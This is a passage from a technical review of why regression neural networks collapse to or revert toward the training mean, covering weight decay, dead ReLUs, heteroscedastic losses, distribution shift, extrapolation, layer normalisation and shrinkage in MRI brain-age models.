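If the correlation is 0.3, a decay of 0.1 shrinks the slope to 0.2, and any decay of 0.3 or more makes the prediction constant. Ziyin and Ueda prove more generally that linear networks with one hidden layer predict a constant once the decay exceeds the strength of the signal. Without a hidden layer, the slope would be $c/(1+\gamma)$, which shrinks as the decay grows but never reaches zero.

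Deeper networks collapse more easily. In one of their examples, the network with one hidden layer collapsed at a decay of about 0.45, and the network with two collapsed at about 0.15. With two or more hidden layers, the all-zero solution is also a local minimum whatever the decay, so training that starts from small weights can get stuck there even when a better solution exists.

The constant in these results is zero, which is the mean only if the labels are centred or the decay does not apply to the last bias. If the decay applies to the bias too, the best constant is $\bar{y}/(1+\gamma)$. For a mean age of 40 and a decay of 0.1, that is 36.4. A constant somewhat below the training mean can therefore be a sign of a penalty on the bias.

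More recent work tracked networks as the decay increased step by step. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, used artificial regression data. The error rose smoothly in networks with one hidden layer and jumped in networks with two. When the networks had two numbers to predict, the signal disappeared in two stages. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, found five main jumps in an MNIST classifier, and at each one the classifier lost the ability to recognise particular digits. A network with slightly too much decay may therefore lose its weaker cues well before it collapses.

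A small training set causes a different problem. With 100 training images, a feature unrelated to age will typically have a correlation with it of about ±0.1 by chance. A real cue with a correlation of 0.05 is then hard to distinguish from the accidental ones. The network can still lower its training loss by using the accidental cues, but they don't help on new images. A developer who picks the decay or the stopping time by the error on held-out images will therefore tend to get a model whose predictions are close to the constant.

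Inactive units also block learning. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. A unit whose value is negative for every image always outputs zero and gets no gradient, so it can't recover while its inputs stay the same. If this happens to every unit in a layer, the layer passes on no information about the image. In *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) trained a ten-layer network with two units per layer to compute $|x|$, which a two-layer network can represent exactly. About 90% of runs collapsed to the mean with each of the eight optimisers they tried. With absolute error, the collapsed networks predicted the median instead.

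They also calculated how likely it is that the signal from a given input dies out before training even begins. For $H$ hidden layers of $n$ units, with the usual symmetric random weights and zero biases, the probability is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-n})^H.$$

A network with nine hidden layers of two units each has a 92% chance of starting out dead. With 64 units per layer, the chance is below one in $10^{18}$, so image networks of ordinary width are very unlikely to start out dead. *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) reports a similar collapse after training, in a network 20 layers deep and six units wide whose last layer had died.

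Wider networks can still lose units during training, and badly scaled labels make that more likely. In *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020) rescaled the labels of four regression datasets. The fit to the training data got worse as the labels' SD moved away from 1 or their mean away from 0. Labels with a very small spread also led to more dead units, but only when the optimiser used momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. With such labels, the best solution lies close to the region where a unit is dead, and momentum can make the weights overshoot into that region. The problem was worse in deeper networks, even with batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network that had prevented the collapse in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

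Very large labels slow training because Adam, a common optimiser, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every update. At a rate of 0.001, the last bias would need about 40,000 updates to get from 0 to 40 by itself. A low learning rate prolongs the early phase in the same way, while a high one can change the weights enough to leave units dead.

The table sets out what each cause should look like under squared error, where "label variance" is the loss of the constant prediction.

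| Cause | Loss curve | Weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Flat near the label variance, perhaps with a late drop | Small gradients; weights still changing slowly |
| Few examples | Training loss falls; held-out loss stays near the label variance or rises | Weights grow as the network fits individual images |
| Strong weight decay | Flat near the label variance from early on | Weights in every layer close to zero |
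| Inactive units | Flat at the label variance, sometimes suddenly | Weights of ordinary size; one layer outputs only zeros; no gradient except in the last bias |
| Learning rate too low | Slow, smooth decline | Weights close to their starting values |
| Learning rate too high | Spikes or swings, sometimes then flat | Large jumps, possibly followed by dead units |
| Labels too large | Far above the label variance for a long time | Last bias still climbing |
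| Labels too small | Tiny from the start, with little improvement | Growing share of dead units |

### Models that also predict a variance

A network that predicts both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$ for each image can also end up with a flat mean by treating real variation in the labels as noise. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced one form of this to the gradient. Under half the Gaussian loss from the previous section, each example's gradient with respect to the predicted mean is $(\mu - y)/v$. Suppose the network is off by 1 year on one face and by 10 years on another, and predicts variances equal to the squared errors, 1 and 100. The gradients then have sizes 1 and 0.1, whereas half the squared error would give 1 and 10.

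The faces that the network predicts worst therefore influence it least, and this gap in influence widens as the network fits the easy faces better. In a demonstration with a slightly noisy sine wave, the network fitted one part of the curve and was still stuck on the rest after 10 million updates. With squared error, it found the best fit in about 100,000 updates. The stuck network's prediction was flat only over the part it failed to fit, so this failure doesn't necessarily make a network predict the overall training mean.

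Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $v^\beta$ and treats that factor as fixed when computing gradients. The pull becomes $(\mu - y)/v^{1-\beta}$. A β of 0 gives the original loss, and a β of 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error does. Seitzer and colleagues generally found 0.5 best, and at that setting the two faces in the example pull equally hard. β-NLL generally did better than the original loss in their tests, which included predicting depth from photographs.

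In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues described a more complete collapse in models with separate networks for the mean and the variance. Even a small amount of regularisation on the mean network could make its output constant, because the variance network could account for all the remaining error. With less regularisation, the mean passed through nearly every training label. They compared the abrupt change between these behaviours to a phase transition in physics. A mathematical model that didn't depend on a particular network architecture showed the same pattern.

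They suggested searching for good settings along a line on which the regularisation of both networks rises or falls together, so that a developer tunes one number instead of two. On standardised labels, where the constant scores about 1, their method had a mean squared error of 0.11 on a dataset about concrete, against 0.55 for β-NLL. On a housing dataset, its error was 1.22, against 0.32 for β-NLL, so it did no better than the constant there.

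The follow-up, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), proves that in its mathematical model both parts need regularisation, because otherwise the loss has no lower limit. It also reports that networks with identical settings could overfit or predict a constant depending on their random starting weights, so one training run is not enough to judge a setting. It uses "mean collapse" for a mean that fits nearly every training label, which is the opposite of collapse to the mean. The experiments used simulated curves, small tables of data and a climate simulation, so they are only indirect evidence about images.

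The loss curve is a poor guide when training such a model, because the likelihood can keep improving as the predicted variances adapt while the RMSE of the predicted mean stays at the SD of the labels. The RMSE therefore needs to be plotted separately.

### Memorisation instead of collapse

Large networks can memorise random labels, so it is not obvious why one would ever end up predicting the mean. If someone shuffles the ages among the photographs, a big enough network can still reach almost zero training error, even though the photographs now contain no information about the labels.

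The mean label is the best prediction for a group of images that the network can't tell apart. But nearly every photograph is unique, so a large network can treat each one as its own group and predict its exact label. Memorising the labels therefore gives a lower training error than predicting a constant. For new images, the best prediction from a dataset with shuffled labels is still the training mean.

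Whether a developer ends up with the constant prediction or memorised labels depends on the size of the network, the length of training and the regularisation. All the images push the network toward the constant, but only one image pushes it to memorise each label, so memorising usually comes later. Weight decay can prevent it. With 10,000 images, chance correlations are around 0.01, and in the one-feature model above, a decay of 0.02 would remove most of them, along with any real cue that weak. Early stopping has a similar effect because the developer keeps the version with the lowest held-out error, which occurs while the outputs are still nearly constant.

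If the network does memorise shuffled labels, its predictions for new images are worse than the constant. As a simplification, suppose it gives a new face the average label of the $k$ training faces that it treats as most similar. That is an average of $k$ random ages, and its expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the SD of the ages. With an SD of 15 and $k = 1$, the RMSE is 21.2 and $R^2$ is −1. With $k = 10$ the RMSE is 15.7 and $R^2$ is −0.1. The constant has an RMSE of 15. Real networks blend their training examples in more complicated ways, but the reason for the extra error is the same, since any variation in the predictions is unrelated to the true ages.

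Memorisation is also harder to notice than collapse. The training predictions lie on the diagonal instead of a flat line, and the predictions for new faces vary plausibly, so memorisation shows up only in the error on held-out images.

With real labels, a network can learn the signal and then memorise the rest. In the earlier example of a single noisy age cue, no model could have an expected RMSE below 10.6 years on new faces. If a network given only that cue had a training RMSE of 2 years, most of the difference must have come from memorisation. A low training error is therefore not evidence that the image contains much information about the label.

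One way to check a stalled network is to train it on ten images without weight decay. A network of reasonable size should memorise them and get close to zero error, however weak the real signal is. If the loss stays at the variance of those ten labels, the likely causes are dead units, a bad learning rate or scale, or a bug. The forum user's age model had such a bug and would have failed this check.

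## Why a trained network can return to the mean on unfamiliar images

The main evidence that a trained network's predictions drift toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) on unfamiliar images comes from Kang and colleagues. They hypothesize that this tends to happen when the inputs have many dimensions, as in photographs, which have thousands of pixel values. They say they can't yet specify when, or to what extent, the tendency holds.

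The hypothesis applies when the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, blurring a photograph of a 60-year-old doesn't change the correct age label.

### Measuring the move toward the constant

The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. Some of the shifts between training and testing were artificial, such as noise added to the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Others occurred naturally, as when networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had to recognise the same kinds of object in sketches and artworks.

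Kang and colleagues trained with three losses, each with its own OCS.

| Loss | What the network predicted | OCS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Probability of each class | Share of each class in the training labels |
| Squared error | Reward for each possible decision about the input, including abstaining | Average reward for each decision |
| Gaussian likelihood | Mean and spread of a continuous label | Training mean and full label variance |

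The squared-error networks predicted rewards rather than a property of the image, such as age. Both tasks with continuous labels used the Gaussian loss. None of the eight datasets covers the most common set-up for image regression, in which a network outputs one number and trains on plain squared error.

The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a set of images is. A separate network, already trained on ImageNet, extracts features from the new images and the training images. A linear classifier then uses those features to predict which set each image came from. The score is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer for the new images. It is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell the sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

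A high classifier score doesn't always mean that the new set is a hard test for the regression model. If the training set contained all kinds of faces and the new set contained only smiling ones, the classifier could tell the two sets apart fairly well, but an age model would probably still work. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

They also measured the average distance between the predictions and the OCS for each set of images. This average is only comparable between sets with similar labels. For example, if the training mean is 40, a perfectly accurate model's predictions for a set of 40-year-olds would be very close to the mean even though the model hadn't reverted to it.

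Across the main experiments, predictions moved closer to the OCS as the OOD score rose. The text result is less convincing than the others because Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift in the Amazon reviews by keeping only new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to make mistakes where they are uncertain, and an uncertain prediction is already closer to the OCS.

### Faces and skin lesions

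The first image regression task was age estimation on UTKFace, with a convolutional network trained on clear faces and tested on increasingly blurred ones. The second, SkinLesionPixels, comes from the benchmark in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023). The network estimates how many pixels a skin lesion covers in a close-up image. The training images came from Austria and the test images from Australia, so this shift occurred naturally. In both tasks, predictions moved closer to the OCS on the unfamiliar images.

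The measure of distance makes this result harder to interpret. For the Gaussian models it was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two whole distributions. If the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and SD $\sigma$, and the OCS has mean $\mu_0$ and SD $\sigma_0$, the divergence is

$$D = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose the OCS has a mean of 40 and an SD of 15. A predicted age of 60 with an SD of 5 is at a distance of 1.54 from it. If the SD rises to 15 and the predicted age stays at 60, the distance falls to 0.89. The distance can therefore shrink a lot without any change in the predicted age. This can't happen in a network that returns only one number, because it has no SD to change.

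A smaller experiment by Kang and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the mean. They trained Gaussian models on MNIST, treating the labels as continuous values, then tested them only on images of the digit 6, rotated by increasing angles. As the rotation increased, the average prediction moved toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) and the predicted variance rose. They point out that the variance would not have risen if unfamiliar inputs simply made every output smaller.

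The results of Gustafsson and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a return to the mean. They tested ten ways of estimating uncertainty on image regression datasets, with intervals meant to contain 90% of the true labels. The intervals contained about that share when training and test images were alike. Under distribution shift, all ten methods became highly overconfident on many of the datasets. Networks that had fully reverted to the mean would have predicted a spread as wide as that of the training labels.

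Part of this overconfidence is compatible with reversion, because some of the shifts changed the labels too. In one dataset of microscope images, the training images showed 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. If the counts are evenly spread, the OCS has a mean of 100 and an SD of about 29. Its 90% interval, about 53 to 147, would cover fewer than half of the test images. But where the labels kept a similar range, overconfidence means that the predicted spread grew too little, so any move toward the OCS was partial.

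### How features shrink and biases take over

A blurred face carries less information about age, so its conditional mean lies closer to the training mean. But the network never trained on blurred faces, so it could not have learned this from the loss. Its return to the mean must come from how its layers respond to inputs they were not fitted to.

A layer multiplies its input features $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$. Training makes $W$ respond mainly to the directions of the training features. For example, if a layer responds only to the first of two features, a familiar face with features (10, 1) produces a response of 10. An unfamiliar image with features (1, 10) produces a response of only 1, even though its features are just as large overall.

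Kang and colleagues measured this alignment as

$$\frac{\|\phi^\top V V^\top\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2},$$

where the columns of $V$ are the directions to which $W$ responds most strongly. The ratio is 1 if the features lie entirely within those directions and 0 if they miss them completely. It fell as they rotated MNIST digits further or added more noise to CIFAR-10 photographs.

Poor alignment makes the product $W\phi$ smaller. In the later layers, the average of $\|W\phi\|^2$ fell steadily relative to its value on training images, and the drop grew from layer to layer. As a rough illustration, suppose a network given a clear photograph of a 70-year-old adds 30 years to a bias of 40. If three successive layers each pass on half the usual signal, the addition shrinks to 3.75 years and the predicted age is about 44.

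Once the features are small, the output depends mostly on the biases. Kang and colleagues isolated the effect of the biases by setting the input to a late layer to zero. The resulting output was close to the OCS for both a cross-entropy model and a squared-error model. They found the same patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the trends were also similar in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

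For age regression, the link between the biases and the mean needs a further condition. Write the last layer as $w \cdot h(x) + b$, as before. When squared error has reached its minimum with respect to $b$, the average training prediction equals the average label, so

$$b = \bar{y} - w \cdot \bar{h},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of the features over the training images. If the features vanish, the network returns $b$, and this is the training mean only if $w \cdot \bar{h}$ is zero. ReLU features are never negative, so nothing guarantees that their contributions cancel. With a mean age of 40 and an average contribution of 15 years from the features, the bias would be 25. An image that produced no features would then get a prediction of 25.

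The order of learning may explain why the biases often end up near the OCS anyway. The last bias approaches the training mean before the features develop, and later training may leave it nearby. However, the checks on the biases covered only classifiers and reward predictors. For the age model, Kang and colleagues report that the features in one internal layer got smaller as the blur increased.

### What the theory proves

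Kang and colleagues prove parts of this mechanism for a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The network uses ReLUs and has no biases, so it is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. It is trained on the loss $e^{-y f(x)}$ by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

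Under this loss, a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs larger. Earlier theory shows that the weights then converge in direction to the smallest weights that separate the classes by a set margin. In deep and wide networks, such solutions have weight matrices close to rank one, so each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction in its input.

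The main theorem says what happens when unfamiliar features miss that direction. If their average component along it is at most $\epsilon$ in some layer, the expected size of the output is at most about

$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C_0$ and $C_2$ are constants. Taken literally, this is a weak limit. As $L$ grows, the second term approaches 1, which is as large as the output the theorem requires on training examples. An intermediate step of the proof contains a tighter term that does shrink with depth, but the final statement replaces it with the looser one.

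A separate result covers networks with a bias in the last layer. After training, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, the training examples closest to being misclassified. If those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, the bias reflects the OCS. If 60% of all labels are +1 but the margin points are split evenly between +1 and -1, their labels sum to zero, so the bias is zero and doesn't reflect the majority class.

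These arguments don't prove that an age regression model reverts to the mean. Squared error penalises outputs that are too large as well as too small, so the argument about ever-growing outputs doesn't apply, and a regression task has no margin points. The theorem also assumes that the features of unfamiliar images don't align with the favoured direction. That assumption has to be tested on real images, and it is false for some of them.

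### Images that move predictions away from the constant

Adversarial images are one exception. These are ordinary images changed slightly to increase the model's error as much as possible. Kang and colleagues made them from MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but the classifier's outputs for them were further from the OCS. Their features were also larger in every layer measured. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the image more closely with the weights, which is the opposite of what happens with rotation or blur.

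The other exception matters more for regression because nobody designed the images to fool the model. Kang and colleagues added impulse noise to UTKFace photographs, setting scattered pixels to extreme values. The more noise they added, the further the age model's predictions moved from the OCS. The features in the layer they examined also grew with the noise, whereas blur had shrunk them.

The predicted ages also rose. Kang and colleagues think, though they are not sure, that the network may have learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles and so predicted higher ages for speckled skin. If they are right, an unfamiliar image can strengthen a learned cue as easily as remove it, and strengthening the cue moves the prediction toward the values associated with it.

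Blurring a face smooths the skin, so a network that relied on wrinkles might predict ages that are too young rather than ages near the mean. The combined distance to the OCS can't rule this out, because a wider predicted spread could have hidden a shift in the predicted mean away from the training mean.

### Networks that extrapolate in a straight line

Other research reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that networks can produce extreme outputs far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, a regression network's output changes linearly, and unless the slope is zero, its magnitude grows without limit.

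*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU classifier's confidence in one class approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number. The paper contrasts this with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near certain stored points. When an input is far from all of those points, the units output almost zero, and the network gives every class nearly the same probability.

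The straight line could in principle begin far away from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it tends to begin close by. For a direction $v$ and a starting point $tv$, their theorem says that

$$f(tv + hv) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\beta_v$ is a fixed slope for that direction. The gap between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers ReLU networks with two layers that are infinitely wide and trained on squared error in very small steps. In experiments with networks of ordinary width and various depths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

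Such a network extrapolates well only if the true relationship is also straight along each direction. Xu and colleagues found that their networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but could extrapolate linear functions if the training data covered enough directions.

Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on $f(x) = x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that continues the slope at $x = 3$ predicts about $6x - 9$ beyond that point, which gives 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. Networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in transformers, usually diverged from the true function too. One returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000.

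Their network with sigmoid units, whose outputs have fixed upper and lower limits, levelled off instead, near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other. The mean of $x^2$ over that range is 3, so a prediction can settle at a constant unrelated to the training mean.

One GELU network out of 15 came closer to showing the mechanism for reversion. All its input weights happened to be positive, so for large negative inputs every unit's output approached zero and the network's output returned to the last bias. This network also had the worst fit of those of its width.

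### When to expect reversion and when divergence

Rocha and colleagues accept both sets of findings and attribute them to different conditions. Reversion is likely when the input has many dimensions, normalisation layers limit the activations and the output has fixed bounds, as class probabilities do. An unnormalised regression network with few inputs has none of these limits and diverges. Image regression falls between the two because a photograph has thousands of dimensions and most image networks contain normalisation layers, but a predicted age has no built-in maximum.

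Bounding the output prevents absurdly large predictions, but it doesn't move predictions toward the OCS. The classifiers that Hein and colleagues analysed have bounded outputs, yet their confidence still approaches 100%, which is usually far from the class proportions in the training data.

Normalisation isn't essential for reversion either, since the networks that Kang and colleagues trained without it showed the same shrinking features. Its effect also depends on the type. Layer normalisation limits the activations because it recalculates its averages for every input. Batch normalisation doesn't limit them once the network is in use, because it then applies fixed averages from training and is a linear step.

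The number of dimensions and the way an image is unfamiliar probably both matter. The theorems about divergence apply to inputs that grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum. Blurring a face or photographing it in another country changes the image's content far more than it changes the overall size of the pixel values.

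A simple ReLU network can make predictions far from its last bias or close to it. Suppose the last bias is 40, there are no other biases, and the features of one face add 30 years to the prediction. If every pixel value could be multiplied by 10, the features would also grow tenfold and the predicted age would be 340. If blur removed most of the patterns that the weights respond to, the features would add only a few years and the prediction would be close to 40. The second case is more relevant to real photographs, although the impulse-noise result shows that a change of content can also enlarge the features.

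### What layer normalisation guarantees

Layer normalisation takes the $d$ values $z_1, \dots, z_d$ in one layer for a single image and rescales them:

$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and SD of those $d$ values. Multiplying all the values by 10 multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by 10 as well, so the result is unchanged. This removes the runaway growth in the example above.

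*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer-normalisation layer bounds the expected prediction of an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained on squared error until convergence. The expectation is an average over the random starting weights. The bound is finite and holds for every possible input, wherever the layer sits in the network. Without layer normalisation, there are training sets for which the expected prediction grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data.

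The proof relies on the fact that an infinitely wide network predicts by comparing a new input with each training input, using a measure of similarity called the neural tangent kernel. Layer normalisation caps the similarity of any input with itself at some constant $C$. Standard kernel theory then gives

$$|E[f(x)]| \le y_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C N}{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the largest label in absolute value, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of similarities between them. Ziomek and colleagues print a slightly different version, with $y_{\max}$ inside the square root and $N$ outside it.

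The bound is finite but can be very large. Since $\lambda_{\min}$ can't exceed $C$, the bound is at least $y_{\max}\sqrt{N}$, which is 11,600 years for 10,000 faces with a maximum age of 116. The theorem therefore shows that predictions stay finite, but not that they end up near the training mean. Ziomek and colleagues also say that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

The guarantee that a network's outputs stay bounded depends on training as well as architecture. Some networks with layer normalisation provably fit the training data as well as possible and still have no limit on their outputs. Gradient descent from ordinary random starting weights avoids those solutions when the network is infinitely wide.

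They also ran a test on UTKFace. A ResNet (a common type of convolutional network) with fixed weights turned each photograph into features, and a small network learned to predict age from them. The training photographs showed people labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the unfamiliar ones showed people labelled "Others". With one layer normalisation step before the first hidden layer, $R^2$ was 0.68 on the familiar groups and 0.47 on the unfamiliar one. Networks without that step did about as well on the familiar groups but clearly worse on the unfamiliar one.

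This result supports using layer normalisation, but it doesn't show reversion to the mean, because a model with an $R^2$ of 0.47 still extracts a good deal of information about age from the unfamiliar faces.

Ziomek and colleagues suggest why Kang and colleagues saw reversion even without layer normalisation. When inputs have very many dimensions, the kernel is nearly constant over a wide range of inputs, and most pairs of training inputs point in almost unrelated directions. Their proof of runaway growth would rarely apply there, because it requires training inputs that point in broadly similar directions. This explanation fits random inputs better than photographs, because raw pixel values are never negative, so two photographs almost always point in broadly similar directions unless the developer centres them first.

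### Vision transformers and pretrained encoders

There is little evidence on reversion in newer image models, and even less for regression. The only transformer in Kang and colleagues' main experiments was DistilBERT, a text model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how vision transformers respond to unfamiliar images, but they concern classification or the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and none measures whether a predicted number moves toward the training mean.

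Vision transformers may behave differently because of their architecture. *GEODE* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, notes that they apply layer normalisation just before the final layer. The feature vector that reaches the final layer therefore has almost the same magnitude for every image and can't shrink toward zero, however unfamiliar the image is. Without learned rescaling, the magnitude is exactly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, or about 27.7 for a typical 768 features.

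Reversion could still happen through their direction. The contribution of the features to a predicted age is

$$w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the weights. If an unfamiliar image produced features at right angles to $w$, the contribution would be zero and the network would return its bias. The results of Kang and colleagues with layer normalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are compatible with this, but those networks were small and convolutional.

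Feature size also varies more between transformers than this description suggests. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that in a SwinV2 model, a widely used vision transformer, the size of an image's features strongly affected its score from a standard detector of unfamiliar images, and the detector tended to miss unfamiliar images with small features. But the assumptions behind detectors that rely on feature size did not hold for every model, so small features do not reliably indicate that an image is unfamiliar.

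For pretrained encoders, the choice of feature layer may matter. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear classifiers on features from different depths of pretrained vision transformers. When the new images differed strongly from the pretraining images, features from the middle layers worked better than those from the last ones. This resembles the finding that signals fade in later layers, but a drop in classification accuracy doesn't show whether a regression model's predictions would move toward the training mean.

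Recent tests of extrapolation in regression mostly use data other than images. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables of numbers. On one task, its predictions for inputs outside the training data stayed within the range of the training labels, which is weaker than returning to their mean.

They also trained a network with five hidden layers on the sine function between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Its output levelled off, as a reverting network's would, but at a constant other than the training mean. That mean is zero, and always predicting zero would have given a relative error of 100%, while the network's error was 156%. However, the input was a single number, and the hypothesis of Kang and colleagues concerns inputs with many dimensions.

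## Predictions squeezed toward the middle of the range

A model can also predict too close to the mean on images like those it was trained on. Squared error favours this shrinkage whenever the image doesn't fully determine the label, so almost every regression model shrinks its predictions somewhat. The amount varies a lot between models, and the overall MAE doesn't measure it.

### Measuring shrinkage

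The most direct measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the predictions against the true labels. A slope of 1 means no shrinkage, and a slope of 0 means that the predictions don't follow the labels at all. Another measure is the SD of the predictions divided by the SD of the labels. The correlation $r$ between predictions and labels links the two:

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{SD(\hat{Y})}{SD(Y)}.$$

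The SD ratio can mislead on its own, because a model that gave each face a random age from the training labels would have a ratof about 1 but a slope of 0. When the predictions are conditional means, the slope equals $R^2$ and the ratio equals $r$. In the earlier example of a single noisy age cue, the slope is 0.5 and the ratio is about 0.71.

Calculating the error separately for different ranges of the label also helps. The overall MAE in that example is 8.5 years, but it is 6.0 years for 40-year-olds and 15.1 for 70-year-olds. The overall figure stays low because the mean age is 40 and only about 2% of the population is over 70. The average signed error is zero because the overestimates for young people cancel the underestimates for old people, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

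### Brain age from MRI

Researchers have studied shrinkage most closely in brain-age prediction. They train a model to predict age from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, usually of healthy people, then apply it to other people. The brain-age gap is predicted age minus true age, and many researchers read a positive gap as a sign of accelerated ageing. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* lists links between a larger gap and lower fluid intelligence, higher mortality and the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

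Shrinkage distorts the gap between predicted and actual age by making young brains look too old and old brains too young. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (Sun, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a three-dimensional convolutional network. The network predicted age from maps of how strongly activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, is linked to activity elsewhere in the brain. Its mean absolute error was 7.30 years for people aged 36 to 90, but 4.69 years for those aged 55 to 60.

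A low MAE can also reflect a narrow age range. In *Mind the gap*, de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of model on two British datasets. In UK Biobank, where ages run from 45 to 82, the MAE was 4.1 years and $R^2$ was 0.53. In Cam-CAN, a Cambridge study of people aged 18 to 87, the MAE was 7.4 years and $R^2$ was 0.75. Ages had an SD of 7.5 years in UK Biobank and 18.4 years in Cam-CAN, so the Cam-CAN model was better relative to the spread of ages, despite its larger error.

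Shrinkage can also shift the average prediction for a whole group. When de Lange and colleagues applied a model trained on the full UK Biobank age range to people aged 65 to 82, its predictions were 6.4 years too low on average. A study that compared these people with a younger group would find that the older group had younger brains for their age, even if everyone was equally healthy.

### What it costs to force the slope to 1

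Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, measured the bias in two cohorts: 662 people aged 36 to 90 from the Human Connectome Project's ageing study, and 36,856 people aged 45 to 82 from UK Biobank. The inputs were measurements of white-matter integrity, in 64 brain regions for the first cohort and 39 for the second, rather than raw images. The results therefore show how regression methods behave on image-derived data, but provide little evidence about image networks in particular.

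They compared four common methods: kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a person's similarity to the training cases; the lasso, a penalised linear model; and XGBoost and random forests, which are both based on decision trees. They trained each method on 300 people from the first cohort or 500 from the second, UK Biobank, and averaged the test results over 100 repetitions. The slope bias, which is how far the slope falls short of 1, was between 0.42 and 0.50 in the first cohort and between 0.63 and 0.71 in UK Biobank.

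Their remedy adds two constraints to training. The average prediction for people younger than the training mean must equal those people's average age, and the same must hold for people older than the mean. The table shows its effect on kernel ridge regression, with errors in years.

| Cohort | Training | Slope bias | Average error, youngest quarter | Average error, oldest quarter | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
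| Connectome | Ordinary | 0.50 | +10.4 | −8.5 | 9.4 |
| Connectome | Constrained | 0.08 | +3.8 | −0.2 | 13.0 |
| UK Biobank | Ordinary | 0.67 | +7.3 | −6.3 | 6.1 |
| UK Biobank | Constrained | 0.07 | +1.5 | +0.1 | 10.8 |

The constraints removed most of the bias in the tails, and Lee and Chen consider the rise in RMSE an acceptable tradeoff. But the loss of accuracy in individual predictions is severe in UK Biobank. If the SD of age is about 7.5 years, as in the sample that de Lange and colleagues used, predicting the mean age for everyone would give an RMSE of about 7.5. The constrained model and the constrained lasso, which has an RMSE of 9.8, both do worse than that.

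### The usual linear correction

Most brain-age researchers leave the training alone and correct the predictions afterwards. They fit a line to predicted age as a function of true age,

$$\text{predicted age} = \alpha \times \text{true age} + \beta,$$

and then use it in one of two ways. The version that de Lange and colleagues set out adds back the difference between the person's true age and the fitted line:

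$$\text{corrected age} = \text{predicted age} + \text{true age} - (\alpha \times \text{true age} + \beta).$$

The other version undoes the line without using the person's true age. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* gives it as

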